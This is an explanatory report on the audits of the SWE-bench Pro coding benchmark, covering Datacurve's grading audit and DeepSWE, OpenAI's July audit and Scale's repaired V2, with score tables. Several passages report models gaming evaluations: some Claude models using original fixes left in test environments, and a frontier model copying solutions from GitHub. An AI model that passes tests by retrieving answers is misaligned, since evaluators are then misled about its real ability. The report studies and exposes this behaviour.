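All of this also applies to competitors' scores in a launch table. For the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic again took those scores from the competitors' own publications, according to Digital Applied. Fable 5's lead of more than 21 points over GPT-5.5 is too large for sampling error to explain, but readers need both companies' settings to know how much of it comes from the model.

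## What did outside audits find wrong with SWE-bench Pro?

In late May 2026, the startup Datacurve published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's hidden tests, which determine whether a solution passes. Datacurve concluded that the tests often misgraded solutions, mostly by rejecting correct ones. It released the audit together with DeepSWE, its own rival benchmark, where the same check found almost no errors.

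### How Datacurve checked the grading

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes Datacurve's procedure. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, for about 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then read the record of each attempt and the final patch, and judged whether the patch solved the task. Datacurve compared these judgments with the hidden test results.

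| Error in the grading | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| False positives (wrong solutions accepted) | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| False negatives (correct solutions rejected) | 24.0% | 1.1% |

In one of the rejected solutions, the original developer had moved some logic into a small private function, `parseRpmQfLine`. The agent wrote the same logic directly where the program needed it, which is equally valid. But the hidden tests called the function by a name that the task description didn't mention, so they could not run on the agent's code, and the task counted as failed. This is the same fault as in pylint-4551. Scale had added its interface sections to prevent it, but the writers evidently missed this name, perhaps because the function was an internal detail that no user of the program would call.

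The false positives came partly from low-coverage tests. Some agents left a feature as a stub, a placeholder that does nothing useful, and passed because no test covered it.

### Shares of what?

Accounts of the audit differ on what its error rates are shares of. VentureBeat reports that the verdict was wrong in roughly a third of all the attempts reviewed. That fits only if both rates are shares of all attempts, so that the 8.5% for accepting incorrect solutions and the 24.0% for rejecting correct ones add up to 32.5%. If the first were a share of incorrect solutions and the second a share of correct ones, the overall error rate would be between 8.5% and 24%. However, VentureBeat also writes that the graders rejected correct solutions "24 percent of the time", which most readers would take to mean 24 of every 100 correct solutions.

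The figures are therefore more likely to be shares of all attempts, unless VentureBeat added two rates that cannot be added. The two interpretations produce scores that differ by several points.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and 60 of its solutions are correct. If the error rates are shares of all attempts, the hidden tests reject 24 of the 60 correct solutions and accept 8.5 of the 40 wrong ones. The model's score is then 60 − 24 + 8.5, or 44.5%.

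If the rates apply to correct and incorrect solutions separately, the tests reject 24% of the 60 correct solutions (14.4) and accept 8.5% of the 40 incorrect ones (3.4). The score is then 60 − 14.4 + 3.4, or 49%.

With DeepSWE's error rates, the same model would score a little over 59% on either reading.

Under the second reading, grading errors would shrink the gaps between models' scores by a fixed proportion. A model that truly solves a share *p* of the tasks would score 0.76*p* + 0.085(1 − *p*), or 0.085 + 0.675*p*, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as less than 7. The first reading gives no such formula, because a share of all attempts depends on which models made them. For example, a model that solves only 10 tasks in 100 cannot have 24 correct solutions rejected.

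### Answers left in the test environment

Some of the test environments contained the original fix, and some models found and used it. Datacurve's judge had a separate verdict for such attempts. According to VentureBeat, it gave that verdict to more than 12% of the reviewed SWE-bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 and by Claude Opus 4.6, around 1% of those by Google's Gemini models, and none of those by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

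Two larger figures for the Claude models also circulated, 18% for Opus 4.7 and 25% for Opus 4.6, but these are shares of passing attempts rather than of all attempts. All of these figures come from small samples. Each configuration had about 90 reviewed attempts, so 12% is about 11 attempts. Each model tried every task three times, so those 11 could come from as few as four tasks.

A pass obtained through this behaviour does not show that the model can write the fix, which is what the resolve rate is supposed to show. VentureBeat allows that the behaviour could be called resourceful, since a model that explores its surroundings thoroughly is often more useful.

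The finding casts doubt on Opus 4.7's disputed lead over GPT-5.5 in April but does not refute it. The lead would vanish if about 9% of Opus 4.7's passes had depended on a fix it found, and Datacurve's figure is twice that. However, a model that looked up a fix might have solved the task without it. CAIS hid the original fixes in its own test of Opus 4.6 and still measured 56.7%, above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported. If a quarter of the model's passes had depended on finding the fix, its score should have dropped to about 40%. CAIS used another harness, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Opus 4.6 could solve many of these tasks unaided. It is also unclear whether the fixes were available to the models in Anthropic's own runs.

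### How DeepSWE is built

SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from changes that developers had already made, whereas Datacurve had people write new tasks for its benchmark. Epoch AI describes a set of 113 original tasks based on 91 active open-source repositories, and the task writers never submitted them to the projects. Models therefore had no published fix to memorise or find when the benchmark came out. The repositories are public, although *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes them as private.

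The tasks are in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. According to a summary of a talk by Datacurve's James Shi, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), the median repository contributes one task, so familiarity with one project helps very little. SWE-bench Pro's public set has an average of 66 tasks per repository.

In one task, the model has to extend ABS, a small programming language. Programmers can already take part of a list in ABS by giving a start and an end. The model has to add a third value, the step, so that they can take every second or third item. The request specifies the notation, `value[start:end:step]`, and requires it to work for both arrays and strings. The model can choose how to change the language's internals.

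Each task comes with a short instruction, a container with the project's code, a reference solution and a hand-written grading program. The people who wrote the grading programs could test what the finished software does and ignore how the code is organised, because they were not simply confirming one developer's fix. The grader for the ABS task only has to run some expressions and compare the results. Such a grader does not need to mention a private function like `parseRpmQfLine`.

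This takes much more work per task than collecting old commits, which is presumably why DeepSWE has 113 tasks and SWE-bench Pro has 1,865.

### Why it spreads models further apart

Datacurve advertises "clearer separation between frontier models". VentureBeat reports that the tested models' scores span about 30 points on SWE-bench Pro and 70 points on DeepSWE. The table compares the first DeepSWE results with the SWE-bench Pro scores that the developers reported. For Claude Haiku 4.5, both figures come from VentureBeat.

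| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 0% |

Much of the difference comes from the size of the tasks. DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines across 7 files on average, compared with 120 lines across 5 files for SWE-bench Pro by Datacurve's count. DeepSWE's instructions are also less than half as long, at about 2,200 characters compared with 4,600, so the model gets less help with the design.

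Longer tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each part of a task right 95% of the time, another does so 90% of the time, and a single mistake fails the task. With two parts, they pass 90% and 81% of the tasks. With ten parts, they pass 60% and 35%, so the gap grows from 9 points to 25.

Datacurve's review of the failures fits this explanation. Claude models missed stated requirements more often than any other family. In about two thirds of those misses, the request listed parallel cases and the model handled only one. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 added a feature to the part of a program that does one thing at a time but not to the matching part that handles several at once. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest requirements. Such a difference in thoroughness would show up much less on short tasks.

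Datacurve's SWE-bench Pro prompt told agents not to modify the testing logic or any of the tests, and the models seem to have taken this as a reason not to write their own tests. Opus 4.7 wrote tests in 28% of its SWE-bench Pro runs and GPT-5.4 in 18%, while on DeepSWE both wrote them in more than 80% of their runs without being asked. Developers often write tests to catch their own mistakes, so the prompt may also have hurt the models' performance.

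Fairer grading probably also explains part of the wider spread, since random grading errors pull scores together. But a wider spread doesn't prove that a test is better, because it can also come from differences that have little to do with programming, such as how well each model works in an unfamiliar harness. Datacurve ran all models in mini-swe-agent, where they edit files through a command line instead of the editing tools that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models to use.

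This may have hurt Google's models most. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported score on SWE-bench Pro was only 3.5 points below GPT-5.4's. In the June results of Datacurve's revised benchmark, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Gemini scored 12% and GPT-5.4 scored 52%. Programming ability alone is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap.

Good evidence suggests that DeepSWE's results are not just noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page analyses more than 36,000 recorded results from 68 test subjects. It fits a statistical model in which each subject has one level of ability and each task one level of difficulty, then uses the model to predict results that were held back. Given a random pass and a random failure from those results, the model rates the pass as more likely to succeed about 85% of the time. Part of this accuracy comes from some tasks being much harder than others, and the results of a consistently unfair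 test could be just as predictable.

### How far can the audit be trusted?

Datacurve had an interest in the result because its audit also advertised DeepSWE. At least one of its claims about SWE-bench Pro is unfair. Datacurve says on its site that SWE-bench Pro evaluates agents on "single-file changes", but its own comparison gives an average of five files. The site also lists the error rates as 8% and 25%, while the detailed results give 8.5% and 24.0%. In its favour, Datacurve published the DeepSWE tasks, the harness and the record of every attempt, so outsiders can check the verdicts. Scale isn't neutral either, because it sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks, as VentureBeat points out.

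Using a language model as judge is a more serious weakness, because the model may accept code that looks right but fails when run. Each such mistake would count as a false negative for the benchmark and inflate the 24%. But the same judge also reviewed DeepSWE, where it hardly ever called a rejected solution correct. If the judge were merely lenient, it should have disagreed with both sets of tests.

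DeepSWE's difficulty explains little of its low false-negative rate. Harder tasks leave fewer correct solutions for the tests to reject, but even if only a third of the DeepSWE attempts were correct, a false-negative rate of 1.1% of all attempts would be 3.3% of the correct ones. A better objection is that Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's instructions and graders together and could polish both before it ran the comparison. The judge may also agree with a grader more often when the instructions are short and clear. For these reasons, the near-zero rates for DeepSWE are more suspect than the high rates for SWE-bench Pro.

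The 900 attempts cover only 30 tasks. Attempts on the same task are far from independent, because a test that requires an unstated function name will reject correct solutions from one model after another. The margin of error on the 24% would be about 3 points if the attempts were independent, and about 15 points if every attempt on a task had the same result. The actual margin is probably closer to 15 points, which would put the rate anywhere from about 10% to 40%.

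The scores of the strongest models suggest that 24% is too high for the benchmark as a whole, or at least for those models. On either reading, the tests rejected at least 24% of the correct solutions. At that rate, a model that solved every task could score no more than 76%, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8% in April, and the best score rose to 80.3% in June. The 30 tasks may have been worse than average. Very capable models may also be better at guessing what a test expects, or may have remembered or found some of the fixes.

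Other checks support the direction of Datacurve's result. Faros AI, another vendor, reports that while auditing its own evaluation method it also saw tests written for one implementation reject good patches that took a different approach. In a July audit with human reviewers, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. That figure is a share of tasks, while Datacurve's is a share of attempts, so it doesn't confirm Datacurve's exact rate, but it makes it very unlikely that the problem was just an error by Datacurve's judge. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since its models trailed Anthropic's on SWE-bench Pro.

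### Faults in DeepSWE

Soon afterwards, *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) tested whether each DeepSWE task's reference solution passes the task's own grader. This check needs no AI model and cost less than a dollar. At first, all 113 solutions failed. Kim found that the test machine was missing a piece of software and ran everything again. This time 109 passed and four failed, and those four failed again when Kim ran each one alone.

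Kim did not claim to know why. The tasks might be broken, the tests might give inconsistent results, or outside software might have changed since Datacurve built the containers. If no solution can pass those four tasks, they lower the highest possible score by 3.5 points. Datacurve's audit could have missed them, because a random sample of 30 tasks would include none of the four about 29% of the time.

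Kim also stood to gain from finding faults, though less. In a funding proposal, *Independent audits of AI benchmarks with receipts anyone can re-run*, Kim asks for money to continue this work alone. But anyone can repeat the check in under an hour.

Datacurve's revised version in June addressed two of the three causes Kim had suggested by repairing tasks affected by changes in outside software and removing tests that gave inconsistent results. It also now grades each submitted change in a fresh container, so nothing an agent does to its own workspace can affect the result. Scores changed by less than 4 points for eight of the ten configurations Datacurve compared. GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67% at its highest effort setting but gained 6 points at medium effort, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 9, though some of these changes are due to chance.

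The new top score was 70%, for Claude Fable 5, with a stated margin of 4 points. GPT-5.5's margin was 6 points, so the two were level. These margins are too small for judging which model is better in general, because they cover only the variation between runs. The choice of 113 tasks adds about 8 points of uncertainty either way to a score near 70%.

Another objection is that DeepSWE is not as "contamination-free" as Datacurve claimed. In *DeepSWE*, a Hacker News thread posted by ammar_x, a commenter called gertlabs said the label holds only for the initial release. This is correct, because Datacurve published the tasks along with the agents' attempts, including the successful ones, so later models can train on them. In June Datacurve searched the source projects for features similar to its tasks and found none, but that search does not cover copies of the benchmark itself. The commenter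 also thought DeepSWE was largely saturated from the start, which is harder to accept because the best model failed 30% of the tasks.

Datacurve acknowledged that the test has few tasks that involve tracking down a bug or reorganising existing code, and none in Java or C++. All the projects are open source and have at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, so the results may not carry over to private company code. SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, includes a set of tasks from commercial code.

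### Artificial Analysis drops SWE-bench Pro

Artificial Analysis made the switch within weeks. It had launched its Coding Agent Index in May 2026 with three parts: a version of SWE-bench Pro called SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and a set of questions about how code works. In June it removed SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA and added DeepSWE, according to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The entry describes DeepSWE only as "long-horizon software engineering" and does not cite Datacurve's audit, so Artificial Analysis may have switched as much for the longer tasks as because of the faulty grading.

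The version history doesn't give rankings from before and after the change, but we can estimate the likely effect on the leading models. Opus 4.7 was 5.7 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro and 16 points behind it on DeepSWE, a difference of almost 22 points. The index now weights its three parts equally. If it also did so in June, the switch from SWE-bench Pro to DeepSWE alone would have raised GPT-5.5 by about 7 points relative to Opus 4.7. The actual shift may have been quite different, because Artificial Analysis used its own version of SWE-bench Pro and tested complete coding agents, such as a model in its developer's own harness.

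Artificial Analysis moved to the repaired version of DeepSWE in September and replaced it with Cognition's FrontierCode in October, although some developers went on to use DeepSWE in launches.

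## Why did OpenAI withdraw its recommendation in July 2026?

On 8 July 2026, about six weeks after Datacurve's audit, OpenAI published its own audit. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken and retracted its February advice to use the test. But the best model had already scored 80.3%, and if 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model should have scored above about 70%. Either models were passing broken tasks or OpenAI had called too many tasks broken, and there is some evidence for both.

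### How the audit worked

OpenAI first ran an automatic filter that checked the instructions, hidden tests and model attempts for each of the 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 tasks (39%) as possibly broken, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways.

For one review, OpenAI built investigator agents on Codex and gave them each project's code and a working test environment. Task descriptions often omit details that a programmer could work out from nearby code, so the agents had to separate these from requirements that nobody could have inferred. They ran tests, inspected files and studied how earlier attempts had failed. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and decided whether the task was broken. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.

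For the other, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task, for a total of about 1,430 reviews. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch before looking at the filter's analysis or a model's attempt. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks both reviews judged broken. One review judged 200 of the 286 tasks broken and the other judged 249 of the same 286 broken, so both must have judged between 163 and 200 tasks broken, or 22% to 27% of the public set.

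OpenAI reported that when the agents had assigned a task to a category of flaw, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says only that both sides agreed in 74% of cases, which readers could mistake for agreement on whether a task was broken.

The 445 unflagged tasks did not get the deeper review, so both counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed. If one in 20 of those tasks was broken, the total would rise by about 22 tasks, or 3 percentage points. The 30% estimate covers only the public set. OpenAI did not audit the held-out and commercial sets, but they probably have similar faults because the same process produced them.

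The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, and people who know that a task is under suspicion may be too ready to find fault with it. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, whereas the agents and the researcher cleared 86 of the 286. This difference may instead mean that the filter was very accurate and the agents too cautious, as OpenAI believes. Giving the engineers some unflagged tasks as well would have tested whether they were biased, and would have given an estimate of how many broken tasks the filter missed.

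### Four kinds of flaw

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. Two of them, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, are what its February audit called "narrow" and "wide" tests. Both can cause a correct solution to fail.

Low-coverage tests have the opposite effect, because they let incomplete solutions pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from the discussion software NodeBB. The task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so a model could pass without adding the feature.

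The engineers chose low test coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents chose it for 4.1%, or about 30. Even the higher figure may be too low, because OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task that nearly every model passes leaves few of those. The LessWrong post reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done using Claude, in which lenient tests were the most common fault, though Claude may have been stricter about missing tests than OpenAI's engineers were.

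The fourth category is the misleading prompt, which contradicts the hidden tests or points the model towards the wrong behaviour. In OpenAI's example, from Open Library, the model has to write code that turns the entries of a book's table of contents into lines of text. The description specifies the format down to the character and shows one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so a model that follows the description fails the task.

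A worse case in the LessWrong audit comes from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its `isnotoneof` operator should return true when a value is not in a list, but the original developers wrote both the operator and its tests with the logic reversed. In one test, the expected answer is "false" even though the number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159 and 4. The developers later corrected the error, but SWE-bench Pro kept the old tests, which reject a correct operator.

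OpenAI blamed the source material. Developers write issues, code and tests for one another, often over a long discussion, and these do not always fit together as a self-contained exam. That explains the Flipt task well but the Open Library task less well, because Scale's writers had produced the descriptions for SWE-bench Pro themselves. They added detail to make the hidden tests fair, but any added detail could contradict those tests.

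Vague and contradictory requests are also part of a programmer's job, but a programmer can ask what a request means, or read the failing test and correct the code. A model working on SWE-bench Pro can do neither, and it gets a single attempt.

### Does the test have a ceiling near 70%?

The software vendor Hyrax (2026) wrote that OpenAI had described a noise ceiling of about 70%. The July post contains no such figure, but subtracting the broken tasks from the total gives a ceiling. A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. The table compares that number with the two counts of broken tasks.

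| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| All other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Noise ceiling | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | at least 56 | at least 105 |
| Broken tasks with low coverage as the main fault | about 30 | about 69 |
| Other broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | at least 26 | at least 36 |

The minimums are exact only if the model passed every task outside the broken group. Each sound task it failed adds one to the number of broken tasks it must have passed.

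Low-coverage tests account for much of the excess. They do not stop a correct solution from passing, so they should not lower the ceiling. Without them, the highest score a model could reach on the remaining tasks would be 76.7% by the agents' count and 75.4% by the engineers'. The best score is still 4 to 5 points higher.

Lucky guesses could cover that remainder, but only if the model passed almost all the other tasks. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) measured how often agents pass tests that depend on unstated names or file paths. On SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, the parts of projects with this fault failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without it, so agents passed the faulty parts about one time in five. At that rate, a model would pass about 33 of the 170 tasks that the reviewing agents judged broken for reasons other than low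 coverage, more than the 26 required.

If the model instead failed 10% of the tasks it could fairly be expected to pass, it would have had to pass about 82 of those 170 broken tasks, or 48%. A strong model may guess better than the agents in Ding's data, since it can infer a project's naming conventions from its code. It may also pass by accident. In the Open Library task, for example, code that left a stray space where an entry had no label might produce the two spaces that the tests require.

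Remembering or copying the original fix would help most on these tasks, because the fix includes the unstated names. Datacurve caught some Claude models using fixes left in the test environment. Hyrax cites a finding by the code-editor company Cursor that more than half of apparent successes may have come from retrieving an answer. That account is second-hand, and the share probably varies a lot between models, but even a little copying would be enough to pass a few dozen broken tasks.

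OpenAI may also have labeled some sound tasks as broken. If the model passed no broken tasks, at most 144 tasks could be broken, yet both reviews must have agreed that 163 were. Mistaken labels therefore cannot explain the whole excess unless both reviews made the same mistakes. They could easily explain part of it, particularly among the 49 or more tasks that only the engineers judged broken.

In an independent count, a commenter on the LessWrong post reported checking the entire set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly strict tests. This is close to OpenAI's two counts, which put the share of tasks broken for reasons other than low coverage at 23% to 25%. "Unsolvable" is too strong for most of the tasks the commenter counted, though, because if 24% were unsolvable, no model could score above 76%.

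A model can therefore score above 70%, but some of its passes will be on tasks where passing is weak evidence of programming ability. A score of 65% can be affected too, because the model may have passed some broken tasks and failed some sound ones.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. Claude Fable 5 scored 80% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 64.6%, a difference of about 113 tasks. Anywhere from none to all of that lead could come from the 200 broken tasks. Ding found that removing the affected tests from SWE-Milestone left its leaderboard order largely intact, although the tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original names. A similar recalculation for SWE-bench Pro would have been useful, but OpenAI published neither a list of the broken tasks nor scores on the others. Ganhotra's proposed audit trail would require a second score of this kind.

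### What changed since the February audit?

In February, OpenAI reviewed only tasks that a model kept failing, and low-coverage tests, which accept wrong code, rarely show up among those. In July, it ran the filter on every public task, passed or failed. That is why low coverage appears as a category only in the July audit.

The February headline figure of 59.4% is not comparable with July's 30%. A fairer comparison is between the 16.4% of all SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI found faulty and the 23% to 25% for SWE-bench Pro, excluding low-coverage tests.

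That makes SWE-bench Pro look somewhat worse than the test it replaced, but the July search was more thorough. When Aggarwal and Hu searched all of SWE-bench Verified, they flagged 23% of its tasks. The two benchmarks may well have been about equally unfair to correct solutions, despite Scale's effort to describe what the hidden tests required.

### Why did OpenAI not find this in February?

Before making its February recommendation, OpenAI had checked the benchmark for contamination but not for faulty tests. It reported no new evidence of contamination in its July post, so the reversal came from examining the tests.

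OpenAI says flaws had become easier to detect than "even a short time ago" because better models made it practical to inspect every prompt, test and patch. This explanation has some merit, since the July audit used agents to investigate 286 tasks several times each and could compare the tests with attempts by much stronger models than existed when Scale released the benchmark.

However, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on 24 February, one day after OpenAI's recommendation. It included the full results for its 100 tasks and asked readers not to switch to SWE-bench Pro. Its author used a Claude model that was already available. Some of the faults, such as the reversed operator in Flipt, are obvious to anyone who reads the test. OpenAI could have found many of them in February by checking a small random sample.

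The faults also mattered less at the time. OpenAI's best score was then 56.8%, below even the engineers' ceiling of 65.9%, so there seemed to be plenty of room for scores to improve. By June, scores had passed every estimate of the ceiling, and other groups were already dropping the benchmark. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed it from its index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored only 31 points on the benchmark, against 64 to 84 on the other parts of the index. After Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, its overall score rose from 65 to 76.

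### Was OpenAI discarding a test it was losing?

The day after the retraction, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. In *GPT-5.6*, Willison (2026) pointed out that Fable 5 had beaten the new models by a wide margin on SWE-bench Pro, and suggested that this "may help explain" why OpenAI published the audit when it did.

Other critics pointed to a different rival, Elon Musk's xAI, which had just launched Grok 4.5. AINews (2026) covered the model in its issue for 7 and 8 July. According to Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), Chinese and other commentators on social media noted that Grok 4.5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 on the benchmark. They accused OpenAI of blaming a benchmark it had trusted while it was winning. The article is a lightly sourced repost edited with AI, so it is better evidence that the accusation was made than of how many people agreed with it.

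OpenAI cannot have begun the audit in response to Grok 4.5, because training engineers and collecting five reviews of each of 286 tasks takes far longer than a day or two. Losing to Anthropic's models is a more plausible motive, since Claude Mythos Preview had been about 20 points ahead since April. Whatever its reasons for the audit, OpenAI could also have timed the publication to soften an awkward comparison.

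OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch post of 9 July, lists SWE-bench Pro scores of 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 80% for Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5. The row has no note about the audit. The text above the table leaves out SWE-bench Pro but mentions DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest scores. On DeepSWE, it scored 72.7% to Fable 5's 69.7%, a difference of about three tasks.

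OpenAI also had reason to care about wrong scores because it uses coding evaluations in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging whether a model is safe to release. A test that rejects correct code can make a model look less capable than it is. That is a good reason to audit benchmarks, but it applied equally in February. The timing is weak evidence about whether the findings are right. Datacurve and the LessWrong auditors, who had no models on the leaderboard, had reported the same kinds of fault.

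### What did OpenAI want instead?

In its post, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and advised developers to examine their results carefully, but it did not tell them to stop reporting the score. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* put this more strongly, describing the post as a call for developers to "ditch" the benchmark.

The benchmark's maintainers had received complaints before. The LessWrong commenter who checked the whole set reported the faults in the benchmark's repository and got no reply. The most concrete response was a repaired version, released in October.

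OpenAI named no replacement this time. It asked for new benchmarks "built by experienced software developers specifically to test model capabilities", with more human oversight throughout. This broke with the method behind both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Ding's comparison of four other benchmarks supports the request. A third or more of the tasks depended on unstated details when the descriptions came from release notes or language-model summaries, compared with almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. However, Kim's check of DeepSWE had shown that hand-written tasks still need an audit.

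## Can SWE-bench Pro be repaired?

Scale AI has published a repaired version of the public set, SWE-Bench Pro V2, which keeps 642 of the 731 tasks. The repair fixes most of the known faults that caused correct code to fail, but does much less about tests that let wrong code pass. The best model solves 99.4% of the tasks in V2, so the strongest models have almost no room to improve.

Scale's small repairs in January and February left other complaints unresolved. Morph describes an August complaint about a task involving the music server Navidrome, where the description calls for returning an empty value but the hidden test checks for a value with the ID "1".

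According to Morph, Scale put the V2 tasks online on 22 September, and the paper by Dan and colleagues followed in October. Nine of its eleven authors work at Scale. The other two work at Reflection AI, a model developer founded in 2024 by two former DeepMind researchers, according to the page for Chowdhery's talk *RL for Autonomous Coding*. Jeff Da, one of the two authors at Reflection AI, was a joint first author of the original SWE-bench Pro paper while at Scale. V2 is therefore largely the work of the company that made the original test. The paper does not rank any model from Reflection AI.

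### How the repair worked

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that follows the description passes and every other solution fails. They first repaired 40 containers, some of which had test files mixed into the gold patch. An automatic audit then flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them until about 700 of the 731 passed.

After two rounds of repairs, two further audits flagged 200 tasks as still suspect. OpenAI's agents had also flagged 200 tasks, but had judged them broken. In one of the further audits, an agent compared each description with the hidden tests and the gold patch, and flagged 161 tasks. In the other, four combinations of model and harness attempted every task, and a language model decided whether each failure was the fault of the model or the task. Attempts by capable models can expose tests that look fair but reject sensible solutions. This audit flagged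 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had missed.

Next, 23 contracted engineers ruled on every flag. They spent 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task, and rejected the flags on 45 tasks. By their rule, a description must state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the original developer implemented it. They never changed a test to match a description, because that would change what the benchmark measures. They dropped a task if the fault was in the tests, the grading software or the container.

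A second engineer then solved each rewritten task from the new description alone, without seeing the original task or the gold patch. Scale kept the rewrite only if this solution passed the hidden tests. The check would probably have caught a fault like the one in pylint-4551, since an engineer who had never seen the name `get_annotation` would be unlikely to choose it. But one passing solution doesn't prove that every reasonable solution would pass, because the engineer may have taken the same approach as the original developer.

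A final review changed another 340 tasks. In 223 of them it changed only the grading files.

Scale also made it harder to pass a task without solving it. The containers no longer include the project's later history, the model cannot reach the internet while it works, and the grader applies the finished patch to a fresh copy of the project. Dan and colleagues report that, during the repair, a frontier model they do not name copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of them. The other 114 are worth almost 16 points on the old public set, so a developer that allowed internet access could have reported a score that was much too high.

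Dan and colleagues also describe a rival repair from September, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, for which another group revised 102 tasks. When that group blocked leaked answers, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 of its failures became passes.

### What was wrong with the tasks?

The table counts each task once, under the fault that its main change addressed.

| Fault | Repaired | Dropped |
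|---|---|---|
| Grading software or container | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the description omits | 119 | 22 |
| Description gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

Scale changed or dropped 480 tasks, or 66% of the public set. That is more than twice the 30% OpenAI called broken in July, mainly because Scale also counted repairs to the grading software. For example, some scripts ran a project's entire test suite when only a few tests mattered, which could use up the available time or memory. Without the first and last rows, 212 tasks remain, or 29%, close to OpenAI's figure. The row for inadequate tests has 34 tasks, or 4.7%, and OpenAI's agents had put low coverage at 4.1%. Dan and colleagues knew of OpenAI's audit,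 so the counts are not fully independent, but Scale made the benchmark and had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

Of the 89 dropped tasks, 73 had a problem that engineers could not fix by editing the description. Engineers rewrote the other 16, but Scale removed them before release, and the paper gives no reason. Inadequate tests were the most common reason for dropping a task. In one Flipt task, the model had to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. The engineers did not write new tests, so they dropped the task.

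### One task before and after

A task from vuls, a program that scans computers for security vulnerabilities, shows how a repair can change the result. The model has to make vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. One hidden test includes an application whose name vuls cannot read. The application is in a folder called `Sample.app`, and the test expects the answer `Sample`.

The old description said to keep names exactly as found, apart from surrounding spaces, so models reported `Sample.app` or an error message, and none passed. The original developer's code removed the `.app` ending, but the description did not mention this.

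The new description tells the model to use the folder name without `.app` when it cannot read the application's name, and to leave other unreadable fields empty. The test is unchanged, and all five systems in the comparison now pass it.

The task is fairer but leaves less for the model to decide. Snorkel AI had already objected that SWE-bench Pro's descriptions specify too much, and V2 adds requirements to 119 of them, though it also removes hints from 18 others. For example, a description for the email program Tutanota used to name the block of code to change, and now states only which error the program must report.

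### How did the scores change?

Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in their developers' own harnesses and the rest in mini-swe-agent.

| Model | V2 (642 tasks) | Hard set (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
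| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

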